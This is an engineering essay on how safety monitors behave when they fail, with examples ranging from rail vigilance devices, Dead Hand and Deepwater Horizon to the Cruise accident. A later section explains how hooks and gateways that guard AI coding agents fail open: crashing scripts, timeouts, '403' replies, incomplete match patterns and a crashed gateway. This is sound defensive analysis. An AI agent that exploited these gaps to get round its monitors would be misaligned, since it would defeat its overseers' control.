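Gärtner uses the two properties to classify systems by what they keep when something breaks. If a system keeps both safety and liveness, it masks the fault, and its users notice nothing. If it keeps safety but may lose liveness, it is fail-safe. If it keeps liveness but may lose safety, he calls it nonmasking. A system that guarantees neither has no fault tolerance.

Each label applies only to a stated class of faults, so one system can have several. Gärtner's example is the ground control system of the Ariane 5 rocket. It masked the failure of any single component, so the launch could go ahead. After two successive component failures, it stopped in a safe state, because protecting the cargo and the launch site mattered more than launching. The label "fail-safe" describes only its response to the second failure.

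The same classification applies to a broken monitor. If the cart's fail-closed monitor fails, the cart stops. It harms nobody but makes no deliveries, so it is fail-safe in Gärtner's sense. If a fail-open monitor fails, the cart keeps delivering but is no longer guaranteed to avoid collisions. The term "nonmasking" fits this case only loosely, because a nonmasking system usually has to become safe again eventually, and the cart will not do so until somebody repairs the monitor.

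Gärtner also observes that detecting a fault can be enough to preserve safety, but preserving liveness requires correcting it. In a machine with a monitor, the monitor detects faults and the fallback corrects them. He adds that both mechanisms must themselves withstand the faults they guard against. A monitor can make the controller fail-safe without being fail-safe itself, so designers also need to plan for the monitor's own failures.

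### Fail-stop, fail-silent and fail-operational

Engineers use three more terms for what a broken part does, and none of them implies that the outcome is safe.

*Byzantine Generals in Action* (Schneider, 1984) defines a fail-stop processor by three properties. It halts before any other processor can see a wrong result, the other processors can detect that it has halted, and part of its memory survives so that they can read it and take over the work. Schneider admits that real processors do not meet this definition, because with a finite amount of hardware, enough failures could always disable the error detection too.

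He therefore uses an approximation that works for up to a chosen number of failures, k. It runs k + 1 copies of the program and keeps 2k + 1 copies of the memory that has to survive, on separate processors. To make one computer stop properly despite one failure, it needs two copies of the program and three of the memory. If the two copies of the program try to write different things, the processors that hold the memory signal both to halt.

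A fail-silent part delivers either a correct result or nothing. Silence alone does not show that the part has failed. When the master fuel computer on the airliner G-VATL lost its outputs, for example, the crew got no warning. A monitor that raises an alarm only when it detects danger has the same weakness, because it is silent both when there is no danger and when it has failed.

In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis and colleagues (2004) distinguish fail-safe from fail-stop, fail-passive and fail-silent. They use fail-stop more loosely than Schneider, for any system whose failures are, to an acceptable extent, only halts. They call the system fail-passive if its output sticks at a constant value and fail-silent if its output disappears. They call a system fail-safe if its failures are all minor, meaning that the harm is about as large as the benefit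 of the lost service. In a catastrophic failure, the harm is orders of magnitude greater than that benefit.

Under that definition, a fail-silent system need not be fail-safe, as with the aircraft that has no flight controls. A fail-safe system can also keep producing output after it fails, such as a lift display that shows the wrong floor but harms nobody. An altimeter frozen at its last reading is fail-passive, but the failure may cause a crash that kills everyone on board.

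Gärtner's definition depends on a list of forbidden events drawn up beforehand. If the designer leaves an event off the list, a system can do damage and still meet the definition of fail-safe. Avižienis and colleagues base their definition on the damage itself, which is harder to prove anything about but closer to what the public means by "safe".

A machine that cannot afford to stop needs parts that keep working after a fault, and engineers call such parts fail-operational. Some aircraft systems have three identical units and a circuit that compares them. If one fails, the other two carry on, and if a second fails, the system detects the disagreement and switches itself off. Like the Ariane ground control, it is fail-operational for one failure only. (Aviation engineers call the switching-off "fail-passive", which is a different use of the word from that of Avižienis and colleagues.)

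### Fail-deadly by intention

The term fail-deadly comes from nuclear strategy, where it was a deliberate contrast to fail-safe. During the Cold War, American bombers that received an attack order flew to a "failsafe point" just outside Soviet airspace and waited. They armed their bombs and went further only if a second order confirmed the first, so a broken radio link prevented an attack.

That rule protects against accidents, but it gives an enemy a reason to destroy the commanders before they can send the second order. A fail-deadly system retaliates even if the commanders are killed, so the enemy gains nothing by killing them and has less reason to strike. The Soviet leadership worried about such an attack in the 1980s, as American submarine missiles became accurate enough to threaten its command posts with very little warning.

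The Soviet Perimeter system, better known as Dead Hand, entered service in January 1985. Valery Yarynich, one of its developers, told *Wired* how it worked. A senior official had to switch it on during a crisis. It then used seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors to look for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil. If it found them, it checked whether its links to the General Staff still worked. If they did, and no further signs of attack appeared for between fifteen minutes and an hour, the system shut down on the assumption that someone with authority was still alive. If the links were down, it passed the power to launch to whoever was on duty in a deep bunker. Command rockets could then fly across the country and broadcast launch orders to the missiles below.

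Accounts of the system conflict. Two Soviet officials confirmed in the early 1990s that it existed, while two others said that its designers had considered an automatic trigger but their superiors had rejected it. In most later accounts, the officers in the bunker make the final decision. As Yarynich described the system, a cut cable alone could not have started a war, because an official also had to have switched the system on and sensors had to have detected an explosion. A fail-deadly system needs more protection against false alarms than most systems do, because a single false alarm could start a war.

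Yarynich's second reason for building Perimeter was that a leader who received an unverified warning could switch it on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow even if he died. Without it, he might have launched at once for fear of losing the chance. If Yarynich was right, the system made a war by mistake less likely, although he was describing a system he had helped develop.

In Britain, each prime minister writes letters of last resort to the commanders of the country's missile submarines, who open them if an attack has destroyed the government. The letters are secret and may tell the commanders not to retaliate, so the loss of command allows retaliation but does not automatically trigger it. The arrangement can still deter an enemy, who cannot count on restraint.

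### Fail-deadly by bad design

Engineers have borrowed the term "fail-deadly" for any device whose failure causes harm, even if the harm serves no purpose. A retaliation system threatens harm to influence an enemy, but a warehouse monitor has no enemy, so a fail-deadly monitor there is a mistake.

The borrowed word "fail-deadly" is still useful if it excludes ordinary fail-open monitors. When a fail-open monitor fails, somebody gets hurt only if the controller also does something dangerous before anyone repairs the monitor, so harm takes two faults. With a fail-deadly monitor, one fault is enough to cause harm. The monitor may release a danger, as when it holds a vent shut on a tank of toxic gas and the vent springs open when the power fails. It may also create the danger, as Auto GCAS might have done if its designers had not guarded against a failed navigation unit.

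The cart's invented figures show how much the distinction matters. They covered only design faults, so suppose the monitor also breaks down physically once in 10,000 hours and takes 100 hours to repair. If it is fail-open and the cart keeps running during repairs, the cart is unguarded about 1 per cent of the time. That adds 0.0001 × 0.01, or 0.000001, missed dangers per hour, raising the total from 0.000002 to 0.000003.

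Now suppose that every breakdown injures someone, perhaps because the monitor can steer as well as brake and swerves when it fails. Breakdowns happen about once in fourteen months of continuous running, so they alone cause 0.0001 injuries per hour and raise the total to 0.000102. The total without a monitor was 0.000101, so even breakdowns this rare cancel the monitor's entire benefit.

Giving a monitor more ways to intervene also increases the harm it can do when it fails. A monitor that can only cut the cart's drive can do no worse than stop the cart at a bad moment, but one that can also steer might swerve it into something.

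A fail-closed monitor can also be fail-deadly. If losing power makes a monitor shut down an aircraft's only flight control computer, the monitor's failure alone is enough to crash the aircraft. The table sorts six cases by what the broken part does and whether the result is harmful.

| Case | What happens when the part breaks | Is the result harmful? | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor trip system that shuts the reactor down | Blocks | No, if cooling continues | Fail-closed, fail-safe |
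| Door lock that unlocks without power | Lets through | Not in a fire; yes if a thief is waiting | Fail-open; fail-safe against fire only |
| Firewall that passes all traffic | Lets through | Yes, if an attack arrives before the repair | Fail-open, not fail-safe |
| Warehouse cart that stops | Blocks | Usually not, unless a tall load falls | Fail-closed, fail-safe with stable loads |
| Aircraft that loses its only flight control computer | Blocks | Yes, in flight | Fail-closed, fail-deadly by bad design |
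| Retaliation system that loses its commanders | Lets through, by passing on the power to launch | Yes, if the officers use that power | Fail-deadly by intention |

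## Blocking on alarm or running on permission

The effect of a dead monitor on its machine depends mostly on how the machine responds to the absence of a signal. An engineer can connect the warehouse cart's monitor to the drive in two ways. In an alarm design, the monitor sends nothing while the aisle is clear and a stop signal when a person is too near. In a permission design, it sends a signal for as long as the aisle is clear, and the drive runs only while it receives that signal.

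While the monitor works, the two carts behave the same way, stopping for a person and moving off once the person has gone. But a monitor that has stopped working usually sends nothing. The cart with the alarm design then keeps moving, because it also receives no signal when the aisle is clear, while the cart with the permission design stops. For faults that silence the monitor, the alarm design is therefore fail-open and the permission design is fail-closed.

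The simplest permission signal is an electric current. Suppose the cart's motor gets its power through a relay, a switch that an electromagnet operates. A spring pulls the switch open, and only current from the monitor through the magnet's coil holds it shut. A flat battery, a blown fuse or a broken wire stops the current, and the spring then opens the switch and cuts power to the motor. Engineers call this "de-energise to trip". Shutdown valves on gas lines work the same way, with current holding the valve open against a spring. Designers often run that current through the contacts of every sensor in turn, so a break at any of them closes the valve.

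The permission design has a price, since every blown fuse now causes a false stop. The cart's invented figures show when the price is worth paying. Each time the monitor breaks, the permission design costs one halt, with harm c2. The alarm design leaves the cart unguarded for some number of hours, T, during which the controller does something dangerous at the rate F_A, with harm c1 each time. Leaving aside the few dangers that a working monitor would also miss, the two designs are equally good when

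c2 = c1 × F_A × T

With c1 at 1,000, F_A at 0.0001 per hour and a repair time of 100 hours, the break-even value is 10. The permission design is clearly better if a halt does 1 unit of harm, but worse if a halt can throw a heavy load onto someone. T is 100 hours only if somebody notices the breakdown at once. If nobody notices for 900 hours, T is 1,000 hours and the break-even value rises to 100.

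### Five faults in the cart

Many machines send permission as data. Suppose the cart's monitor is a small computer that sends the word "permit" to the drive ten times a second, and the drive cuts the motor when three messages in a row fail to arrive. The table compares how this cart and an otherwise identical cart that blocks on alarm respond to five faults.

| Fault | Alarm design | Permission design with a plain "permit" |
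|---|---|---|
| The monitor loses power | No alarm can come; the cart runs on | Messages end; the cart stops |
| The wire to the drive breaks | The alarm cannot arrive; the cart runs on | Messages end; the cart stops |
| The monitor's processor freezes | The program never raises the alarm; the cart runs on | The program sends nothing more; the cart stops |
| The output sticks at "permit" | The output cannot change to "stop"; the cart runs on | "Permit" keeps arriving; the cart runs on |
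| The link repeats an old message | The old message takes the place of the alarm; the cart runs on | The old "permit" keeps arriving; the cart runs on |

An output can stick when a separate transmitter chip keeps sending the last value it received from the processor, even if the program has since changed that value. A link can repeat an old message when a network device between the monitor and the drive stores the message and keeps delivering it. In both cases the drive keeps receiving well-formed permissions, though the monitor may have withdrawn permission or stopped working. The plain permission signal protects against messages that stop arriving, so it doesn't protect against these two faults.

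The design of the permission signal also affects what happens when the processor freezes. If permission is a steady voltage on an output pin, a processor that freezes while the aisle is clear will usually leave the pin at that voltage, and the cart keeps moving, just as it would with a stuck output.

### Signals that have to change

One remedy for a stuck output is to signal permission with an alternating voltage instead of a steady one. The monitor switches its output between high and low many times a second and sends it to the relay through a transformer, which passes only alternating voltage. If the output sticks at either level, no current reaches the relay's coil and the spring opens the switch.

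The program that reads the scanner should trigger each change in the alternating signal, and only after it has finished a full check. If a hardware timer alternates the signal by itself, the pulses will continue even after the program has frozen.

Pulses do not protect against a network device that records and replays them. To guard against this, the monitor can number its messages, and the drive can reject any number that is not higher than the last one it accepted. A repeated "permit" then counts as no message, and after three of them the cart stops. At ten messages a second, though, a counter with 256 values starts again after 25.6 seconds, so a message recorded in the previous round could be accepted if it arrived at the right moment. A longer counter makes that much less likely.

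Sequence numbers also cannot reveal a uniform delay. If a congested link holds every message for five seconds, the numbers still arrive in order, but each message shows only that the aisle was clear five seconds ago. A cart moving at 1.5 metres per second has travelled 7.5 metres since then.

A timed question-and-answer check also deals with the delay. The drive sends the monitor a fresh random number and starts a clock. The monitor combines the number with the results of its own calculation and sends back an answer. The drive accepts "permit" only if the answer is correct and arrives within, say, a tenth of a second. A frozen processor gives no answer, a stuck output gives the wrong one, an old message answers an earlier number, and a delayed message arrives too late. If each step of the monitor's program contributes to the answer, skipping the scanner reading also makes the check fail.

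The exchange shows only that the monitor's program is running now and in the right order. A monitor with a dirty scanner can return the correct response every time and still permit a collision. The unit that sends the challenges can also break. If its random number generator sticks at one value, a stored response to that value will keep passing until someone notices the fault.

Each extra condition on permission adds another way to lose it. Suppose the link drops one message in a thousand. If the drive cut the motor at the first missing message, the cart would halt about 36 times an hour. Waiting for three missing messages in a row reduces that to about once in 28,000 hours if the losses are independent. That assumption is optimistic because radio interference tends to come in bursts. If the monitor dies, the wait delays the motor cut by 0.2 seconds, during which the cart travels another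 0.3 metres.

### The dead man's switch and the watchdog timer

Railways encountered the problem of a stuck permission signal long before they had computer networks. A dead man's switch gives the train permission to run only while the driver holds down a handle or pedal. If the pressure stops, the train cuts its power and applies the emergency brake. The same kind of device stops a lawnmower's blades when the user lets go of the bar.

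The switch detects only pressure, so an unconscious driver can still hold it down. In 2003, near Waterfall, south of Sydney, a train driver had a fatal heart attack and his slumped body kept the pedal down. In the cart's terms, the output had stuck at "permit". Some pedals guard against this by having three positions and letting the train run only in the middle one, because a slumped driver's weight is likely to push the pedal past it.

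Most modern trains add a vigilance device. A buzzer sounds every minute or so, and the driver must release the pedal and press it again, or move another control, within a few seconds. If the driver doesn't respond, the brakes come on. This works like the timed question-and-answer check, with the driver in place of the processor, and it has the same limit. A driver who responds is awake enough to do so, but may not be watching the signals.

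A watchdog timer does the same job for a computer. It is a counter, on its own hardware, that runs down to zero, perhaps over 0.3 seconds. The monitor's program resets the counter each time it completes a cycle. If the program freezes, the counter reaches zero and the watchdog cuts the drive or restarts the processor.

A common mistake is to put the reset command in a routine that the processor runs at fixed intervals, separately from the main program. That routine may keep running when the main program hangs, and then the watchdog never trips. The cart's program should send the reset only after it has read the scanner, compared the distance with the limit and updated its output. Some watchdogs also trip if a reset comes too early, as can happen when a program is stuck in a short loop.

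The watchdog's response to a failure matters as much as detecting it. Suppose it restarts the monitor, which takes four seconds. The cart with the permission design stands still for most of that time because no permission arrives, while the cart with the alarm design travels six metres down an unmonitored aisle.

A system can also respond to silence by trying to restore contact instead of stopping. Many spacecraft carry a timer that resets whenever a valid command arrives from Earth. If the timer runs out, the receiver may have failed, so the spacecraft works through a list of alternatives, such as switching to a backup receiver, until a command gets through. Voyager 2 recovered from a receiver failure this way.

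### Three kinds of fail-safety on the railway

The railway signalling standard EN 50129 sorts such arrangements into three kinds of fail-safety: inherent, composite and reactive. *System Design Approach*, a guide from the chip maker Microchip, explains them with circuits.

Inherent fail-safety relies on a single component whose credible failures are all harmless. Microchip's example is an optocoupler, a part that passes a signal as light across an insulating gap. The insulation depends on the gap's material and width, which don't change over the part's life, so a dangerous breakdown is extremely unlikely in normal conditions. The cart's relay nearly meets this standard because its spring pulls the switch open whenever the current stops. It falls short if the contacts can weld together, so the designer has to rule that out or guard against it separately.

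A processor cannot meet this test because nobody can list all the ways it might fail. Microchip cites a note in IEC 61508, the general standard for safety electronics, which states that engineers do not know enough about how a single chip fails to rely on it at the highest of the standard's four safety levels. To reach that level, they combine parts that individually fall short of it.

With composite fail-safety, at least two independent units perform the same function, and the machine takes a permissive action only if they agree. The cart could have two monitors, with their relay switches in series in the motor's supply. If one monitor sticks at "permit", the other can still cut the drive, and it does so quickly because both run continuously. But either monitor can also stop the cart by mistake, so false stops roughly double.

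Reactive fail-safety uses one unit to do the work and a second, often much less powerful, to detect a dangerous fault in the first and force the safe state. A watchdog that cuts the cart's drive is an example. Unlike composite fail-safety, this arrangement lets a wrong output reach the machine for a short time. Microchip describes a faulty first unit that switches its output to the permissive state, where the output stays until the second unit detects the fault and disconnects the first. This must all happen within a maximum time that the designer works out from the hazard.

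The cart's stopping distance was a little over 1.4 metres. If the second unit takes half a second to notice a false "permit", the cart travels another 0.75 metres before it starts braking, for a total of nearly 2.2 metres. If the designer had set the monitor's limit at 1.5 metres, the cart would hit the person even though the system detects the fault every time.

### The Deepwater Horizon blowout preventer

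The spring in the cart's relay stores the energy needed to open the switch. The automatic closing system on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig had no such spring and needed working batteries and correct wiring to act. The US Chemical Safety Board examined the system in a 2014 report on the blowout of 20 April 2010 at the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico.

A blowout preventer is a stack of large valves on top of a well at the seabed. One of them, the blind shear ram, has blades that cut through the drillpipe and seal the well. The crew could close it from the rig. An emergency system, the AMF/deadman, was supposed to close it automatically if the preventer lost electrical power, communications and hydraulic pressure from the rig. It resembled a permission design in that losing these connections was the trigger. But to close the ram, a control pod on the preventer still had to detect the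 loss and use battery power to open a solenoid valve, an electrically operated valve that releases the pressure to drive the blades.

The preventer had two of these pods, blue and yellow, so that either could do the job. Some wires in the blue pod were missing or disconnected. The Board believes that this made the pod register a loss of power and communications while the rig was still working normally. The pod then began monitoring for a loss of hydraulic pressure, which drained its 27-volt battery before the day of the blowout.

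The yellow pod had a different fault. Its solenoid valve had two coils for redundancy, and somebody had wired one of them backwards. When both coils were on, their magnetic fields cancelled out and the valve stayed shut. But each coil had its own 9-volt battery, and one battery was probably dead, which would have left the other coil to work unopposed. The Board tested a similar valve with the same miswiring, and it opened when one of the two power supplies failed.

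So a dead battery probably cancelled out a wiring error and let the emergency system fire, a few minutes after the crew had temporarily sealed the well with another ram. The drillpipe had buckled and lay partly outside the system's blades, so they punctured the pipe without severing it, and oil and gas began to flow again.

The Board considered this the most likely scenario, but it contradicts earlier investigations, and the Board could not rule out every alternative. If the scenario is right, the dependence on batteries did not cause the spill, since a ram with perfect electronics would have met the same buckled pipe. The case is better evidence of how easily such a dependence disables a safeguard, because one pod was already useless and the other had a fault that should have disabled it. A spring-driven ram would have avoided both faults. But it would also have cut the drillpipe at every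 loss of power, making false stops very expensive, which may be why nobody built it that way.

### When the wire is a function call

An AI agent's monitor is usually software, with no wire to break. The agent's program calls a checker, waits for a reply and acts on it. The checker may take so long that the caller gives up (a timeout), crash and raise an exception (an error signal), or send a malformed reply that the caller cannot read. A programmer has to decide what the agent does in each case, and often makes that choice without realizing it.

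The difference between an alarm design and a permission design can be a single line of code. An alarm design blocks the action only if the checker replies "deny", so a timeout, an exception or a garbled reply lets the action go ahead. A permission design runs the action only if the checker replies "allow", so the same failures block it. The two designs behave identically in every test in which the checker works.

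The faults that defeat a plain permission also occur in software. A developer may put in a dummy checker that always returns "allow" and forget to remove it. A program that stores verdicts to save time may apply an old "allow" to a new command. Each reply can include an identifier for the exact request, which serves the same purpose as the sequence number when the caller compares it with the request it is about to carry out.

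Claude Code, the programming agent, lets users add their own monitors through hooks. A hook is a script, web service or other check that runs at a fixed point, such as just before a tool call. A script reports its result through an exit code, the number a program returns when it ends. Code 2 blocks the tool call. A 2025 version of Anthropic's documentation classes every code other than 0 and 2 as a non-blocking error, after which execution continues. *Claude Code Hooks Explained*, a guide that its author checked against the official documentation in July 2026, describes the same behaviour and stresses that code 1 does not block the call. Programs conventionally return code 1 when they fail, and a Python script returns it when it crashes. A script meant to block dangerous deletions therefore fails to block one if an unexpected file name makes the script crash.

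Hooks that run as web services have a similar default. According to Armadillo's *claude code hooks*, a third-party guide from March 2026, a failed connection, a timeout or an error status lets the action proceed. To block it, the service has to return a success status with the refusal in the body of its reply. A service that answers a dangerous request with "403 Forbidden", the usual way for a web service to refuse, would let it through. The guide gives a default timeout of 600 seconds, so a service that hangs could delay the agent for ten minutes before the action proceeds.

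A hook can also call a tool on an MCP server, a program that offers tools to AI agents through a common protocol. Anthropic's current reference specifies that execution continues if the tool reports an error or the server is not connected. It also describes a fault much like a cut wire, in which a hook never runs because the pattern that selects the tools it checks is incomplete. To cover all the tools on a server called "memory", the pattern must end in a full stop and an asterisk. Without that ending it matches none of them, and from the outside the hook looks the same as one that finds nothing wrong.

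These defaults are less risky than they may sound, because a hook adds to the agent's own permission rules. If a script returns 0 and prints nothing, the call still goes through the normal permission process. Anthropic advises users to put firm prohibitions in the permission rules, because the filter that decides whether a hook runs is only best-effort. When that filter cannot determine what a shell command would do, it runs the hook anyway, which errs slightly toward caution. Since version 2.1.295, users can also set a script or web hook to block the action when the hook fails. But they have to know that the setting exists, and someone who has written a hook to block actions may well assume that it already blocks them when it fails.

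### Cisco's three settings

DefenseClaw, a security layer from Cisco, puts hooks into coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Each hook sends the proposed prompt or tool call to a separate program, the gateway, which decides whether to allow it. Cisco has a documentation page called *Fail modes* because "fail open" and "fail closed" apply to three different settings in the product.

One setting determines what happens when the gateway sends an invalid reply, such as malformed data or a message with no decision in it. Another applies when the hook cannot reach the gateway or the gateway reports an internal failure. By default, both let the action through with a warning. A third setting overrides the first for a single session.

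Cisco treats a gateway that is unreachable differently from one that returns nonsense. An unreachable gateway may only be restarting, and Cisco judges that disabling a developer's tools for those few seconds is worse than a short gap in inspection. Nonsense more likely means that somebody has set the system up wrongly, and blocking makes the mistake impossible to ignore. Cisco nonetheless recommends allowing actions in both cases on developers' laptops, on build machines and in ordinary production. For strict production systems, it recommends blocking on nonsense but allowing actions when the gateway is unreachable. It recommends blocking in both cases only for regulated systems that several customers share, where no inspection may be missed, and says their operators should have someone paged as soon as the gateway goes down.

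The argument is reasonable for a restart. It is weaker for a gateway that crashes and stays down, because the gap then lasts until somebody reads the warnings. The "strict" arrangement blocks an action if the gateway sends a garbled reply but blocks nothing while the gateway is down, so an attacker could remove the check by crashing the gateway.

Older installations may also contain a setting called fail_mode for each agent, with the value "closed". The hook scripts do not read it. Cisco keeps it for compatibility, and users can still change it in the configuration editor, where a label points them to the setting that works. An administrator who opens the configuration file could see "closed" while every hook on the machine fails open. The command "defenseclaw guardrail fail-mode" shows the setting that the hooks read for nonsense replies. Stopping the gateway would not reveal that setting's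 value, because a separate setting covers an unreachable gateway.

Even with both working settings set to fail closed, the system can still fail open through the hook script. DefenseClaw blocks an action by having the script return code 2. If the script crashed with code 1, Claude Code's default would apply and the action would proceed, unless the user had changed that default too.

### A robot that needs permission to start

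Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, chose to block actions by default for robots that AI agents control. Their framework puts a "governance layer" between the agent and the robot. The agent can only request a skill, such as grasping an object. One check decides whether the robot may use that skill in its present surroundings, and another applies limits such as force and speed caps and forbidden zones. The robot accepts commands only from this layer, so every action needs permission to start.

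Once the action has begun, the system switches to an alarm design. A component called the watcher follows the robot's sensors and steps in if it detects a violation; otherwise the action continues. The difference showed in simulated trials with a robot arm on a mobile base, where the checks before the start intercepted 96.2 per cent of unauthorised actions, while the watcher caught only 61.3 per cent of the violations that arose while the robot was moving.

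The 61.3 per cent figure is weak evidence of how real sensors would perform, however. The simulation decided at random whether the watcher noticed each violation, with a probability of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9 depending on the setting. Qin and colleagues chose these probabilities, which average 0.6, so the result is close to what they put in. When they raised the probability to 1 in every setting, detection rose to 96.4 per cent. They kept it lower in the relaxed settings to avoid false alarms, but the sweep did not measure false alarms.

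The figure for people near the robot was 24.8 per cent, the worst of the six kinds of violation. The watcher reacted to people in only one of its four settings, the one designed for shared spaces. A real robot with the wrong setting selected would also ignore people, and the permission it received at the start would not protect someone who walked up afterwards.

In these trials, 99 per cent of permission requests took less than a millionth of a second. On a real robot, Qin and colleagues expect the messages between programs to add 0.1 to 0.5 milliseconds, still well below the 1 to 10 milliseconds in which a robot arm typically updates its commands. They would still keep the fastest reactions, such as last-moment collision avoidance, in the controller or in hardware.

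If the governance layer crashes or stops responding, the framework halts all actions. Qin and colleagues did not test this in their trials, since they injected faults only into the agent's requests and the robot's behaviour, not into the layer itself. For future work, they propose a watchdog for the layer, redundancy, and formal verification of its rules. They also warn that halting may cause failures in time-critical operations, because a robot often cannot pause safely in the middle of a physical task.

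## When stopping is safe and when it is not

A fail-closed monitor puts a familiar rule into practice: if in doubt, stop. The rule suits most warehouse carts, and engineers apply it to many other machines without spelling out what it assumes. It has four premises:

1. The machine has a safe state.
2. It can reach that state from wherever it is now.
3. It can get there before anyone comes to harm.
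4. It can stay there until somebody deals with the problem.

If any of them is false, stopping may do more harm than carrying on. The table shows whether each of the four holds for the cart and for three machines that are harder to stop.

| Premise | Cart | Car on a motorway | Aircraft in flight | Software agent changing a database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A safe state exists | Standing still with a stable load | Standing clear of traffic | Parked on the ground | All the changes made, or none |
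| The machine can reach it from here | Yes, with working brakes | Only if the way to the roadside is clear | Only with working controls and a runway in range | Only if it can finish or undo every step |
| It can get there in time | Within 2.4 metres at 2 metres per second | In seconds or in several minutes | In minutes or hours | Before other programs use half-changed data |
| It can stay there | Yes, if the brake holds without power | Yes, away from traffic | Yes on the ground; in the air, until the fuel runs out | Yes, unless it keeps other programs waiting |

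### The cart

For the cart, time is usually the premise in doubt. Suppose it travels at 2 metres per second, with the same reaction time and brake as before. The stopping distance is then

v × t + v² / (2a) = 2 × 0.2 + 2² / (2 × 1) = 0.4 + 2 = 2.4 metres

The monitor must therefore act while the person is at least 2.4 metres away. The cart needed a little over 1.4 metres at 1.5 metres per second, so increasing its speed by a third increases the distance by about two-thirds. If the person is walking towards the cart at 1.5 metres per second, they cover another 3.3 metres in the 2.2 seconds the cart takes to stop, so the monitor must act while they are at least 5.7 metres away.

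If someone steps out from behind a rack 2 metres ahead, the cart hits them at about 0.9 metres per second even if the monitor works perfectly. Braking is still right, because otherwise the cart would hit them at full speed. To prevent the collision, the designer has to make the cart slower near blind corners. Where the racks hide people until they are a metre away, the same equation gives a top speed of about 1.2 metres per second.

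*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything yet, but no driver or computer can prevent the crash. A monitor therefore has to act while the machine can still avoid breaking a safety limit.

The fourth premise can fail too. A cart on a ramp will roll away when its battery dies if its brake needs power to hold, but it will stay in place if a spring applies the brake and a current releases it.

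### The car, the aircraft and the software agent

A car that stops in a motorway lane is still in danger from the traffic behind it. Suppose another driver travelling at 30 metres per second first sees the stopped car from 100 metres away. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and braking at 6 metres per second squared, that driver needs 45 + 75 = 120 metres to stop, and hits the car. The safe state is at the roadside, and the car may have to drive for some time with a fault to get there. *A Formally Verified Fail-Operational Safety Concept for Automated Driving* (Fu, Groote and colleagues, 2020) cites an earlier design whose developers warned that finding a safe place to stop could take several minutes. Traditional cars could manage with fail-safe parts partly because a human driver was there to take over, but a car without a driver has to be fail-operational.

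Some faults need a milder response than a stop. In *HALO*, Harder, Kulkarni and Behl (2025) describe a monitor for a driverless racing car built to exceed 170 miles per hour. Depending on the fault, the monitor switches to a more reliable source of data, blocks the improper behaviour, or stops the car if necessary. They criticise earlier racing software that could respond only by stopping.

An aircraft in flight has no place to stop. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* suggests circling in a safe area instead, which works until the fuel runs low. A spacecraft can wait longer, because it can follow an ellipse around another spacecraft without firing its engine.

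Stopping a software agent is easy but may leave its work half done. Suppose an agent is moving 10,000 customer records from an old table to a new one in batches of 500, deleting each batch from the old table after copying it. If a monitor stops the agent after twelve batches, a website that still reads the old table can no longer find 6,000 customers.

Database software offers a remedy called a transaction, a group of changes that takes effect completely or not at all. If the agent makes the whole move in one transaction, the monitor can end it at any point and the database discards the unfinished work. The monitor has to end the transaction rather than just pause the agent, since a paused agent may keep the records locked while other programs wait. Ending the transaction cannot take back a payment or an email that the agent has already sent. The designer should therefore place the monitor's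 check before the first step that nobody can undo.

Robots have the same difficulty, but they don't have transactions to help. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, note that a failed attempt may damage an object or leave the robot unable to continue its original plan. The robot then needs a way to recover, a safe way to end the task, or help from a person.

### The Cruise accident

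On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman on a crossing in central San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, reconstructed what followed, and Cruise (2024) filed a redacted version of the firm's report with California's utilities regulator.

The woman landed in the car's lane 0.78 seconds before it hit her, when the car was 6.55 metres away and moving at about 18.4 miles per hour. That was the last moment when a command to brake could have prevented the collision. The car began to brake 0.25 seconds before impact and was moving at 18.6 miles per hour when it hit her. Exponent thought a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too.

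The car stopped about 1.8 seconds after the impact. It then set off again with the woman underneath, reached 7.7 miles per hour and dragged her about 20 feet.

The second movement was a programmed response. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that after a collision the software either pulled the car over out of traffic or kept it where it was, depending on who else was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. The software was no longer tracking the woman's position correctly and wrongly registered a side collision, so it directed the car to pull over into the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software did not classify the spot as a place to stop.

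A much cruder check detected that the left rear wheel had turned out of step with the others and triggered an immediate stop 5.8 seconds after the impact. The car came to rest three seconds later. Its side camera had the woman's legs in view throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never identified or tracked them.

Pulling over makes sense when traffic in the lane is the main danger, as on a motorway, and the car can reach the roadside safely. In this case, the car could not get there without dragging the woman. Exponent concluded that an attentive driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without investigating. A safer rule would keep the car stopped after any contact unless its sensors confirm that nobody is under it or in its way. Such a car would sometimes block a lane after a harmless bump. But NHTSA, the American road safety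 regulator, warned in its recall notice that further movement after a crash can worsen injuries or cause another crash.

The recall covered 950 copies of the software. Cruise estimated that a similar collision, with a risk of serious injury, could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven just over five million miles by the time of the accident, so the estimate may be optimistic, though a single accident is weak evidence. Cruise said a car with the updated software would have stayed where it was.

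### Handing over while recovery is possible

A machine that cannot simply stop needs a fallback that can take it somewhere safe, and the monitor has to hand over while the fallback can still succeed. Sha's Simplex architecture does this by keeping the machine in its recovery region, where the simple controller can always regain control. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* treats Simplex as one member of a wider family, called run-time assurance, and gives a test for whether a state x is recoverable:

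φ(t; x) is in A for every t from 0 to T, and φ(T; x) is in B

φ(t; x) is the state the machine would be in if it started from x and the fallback controlled it for t seconds. A is the set of all states that break no safety limit, and B is a smaller set within A where the fallback can keep the machine indefinitely. For the cart, the fallback is the brake, A is every state in which the cart is not touching anyone, and B is standing still at a distance from the person. For an aircraft, B might be a set of safe circular flight paths.

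This test contains the four premises. A set B must exist, and the fallback must take the machine from x to B within T seconds without breaking a safety limit on the way. The fallback must also be able to keep the machine in B afterwards.

The monitor repeats the test before each command. Suppose the cart moves at 2 metres per second and the monitor checks ten times a second, so the cart travels 0.2 metres between checks. If a person is standing 2.7 metres ahead, one more cycle at full speed would leave 2.5 metres. The cart needs 2.4 metres to stop, so the monitor allows the command. At the next check, one more cycle would leave only 2.3 metres, so the monitor brakes at 2.5 metres and the cart stops with 0.1 metres to spare.

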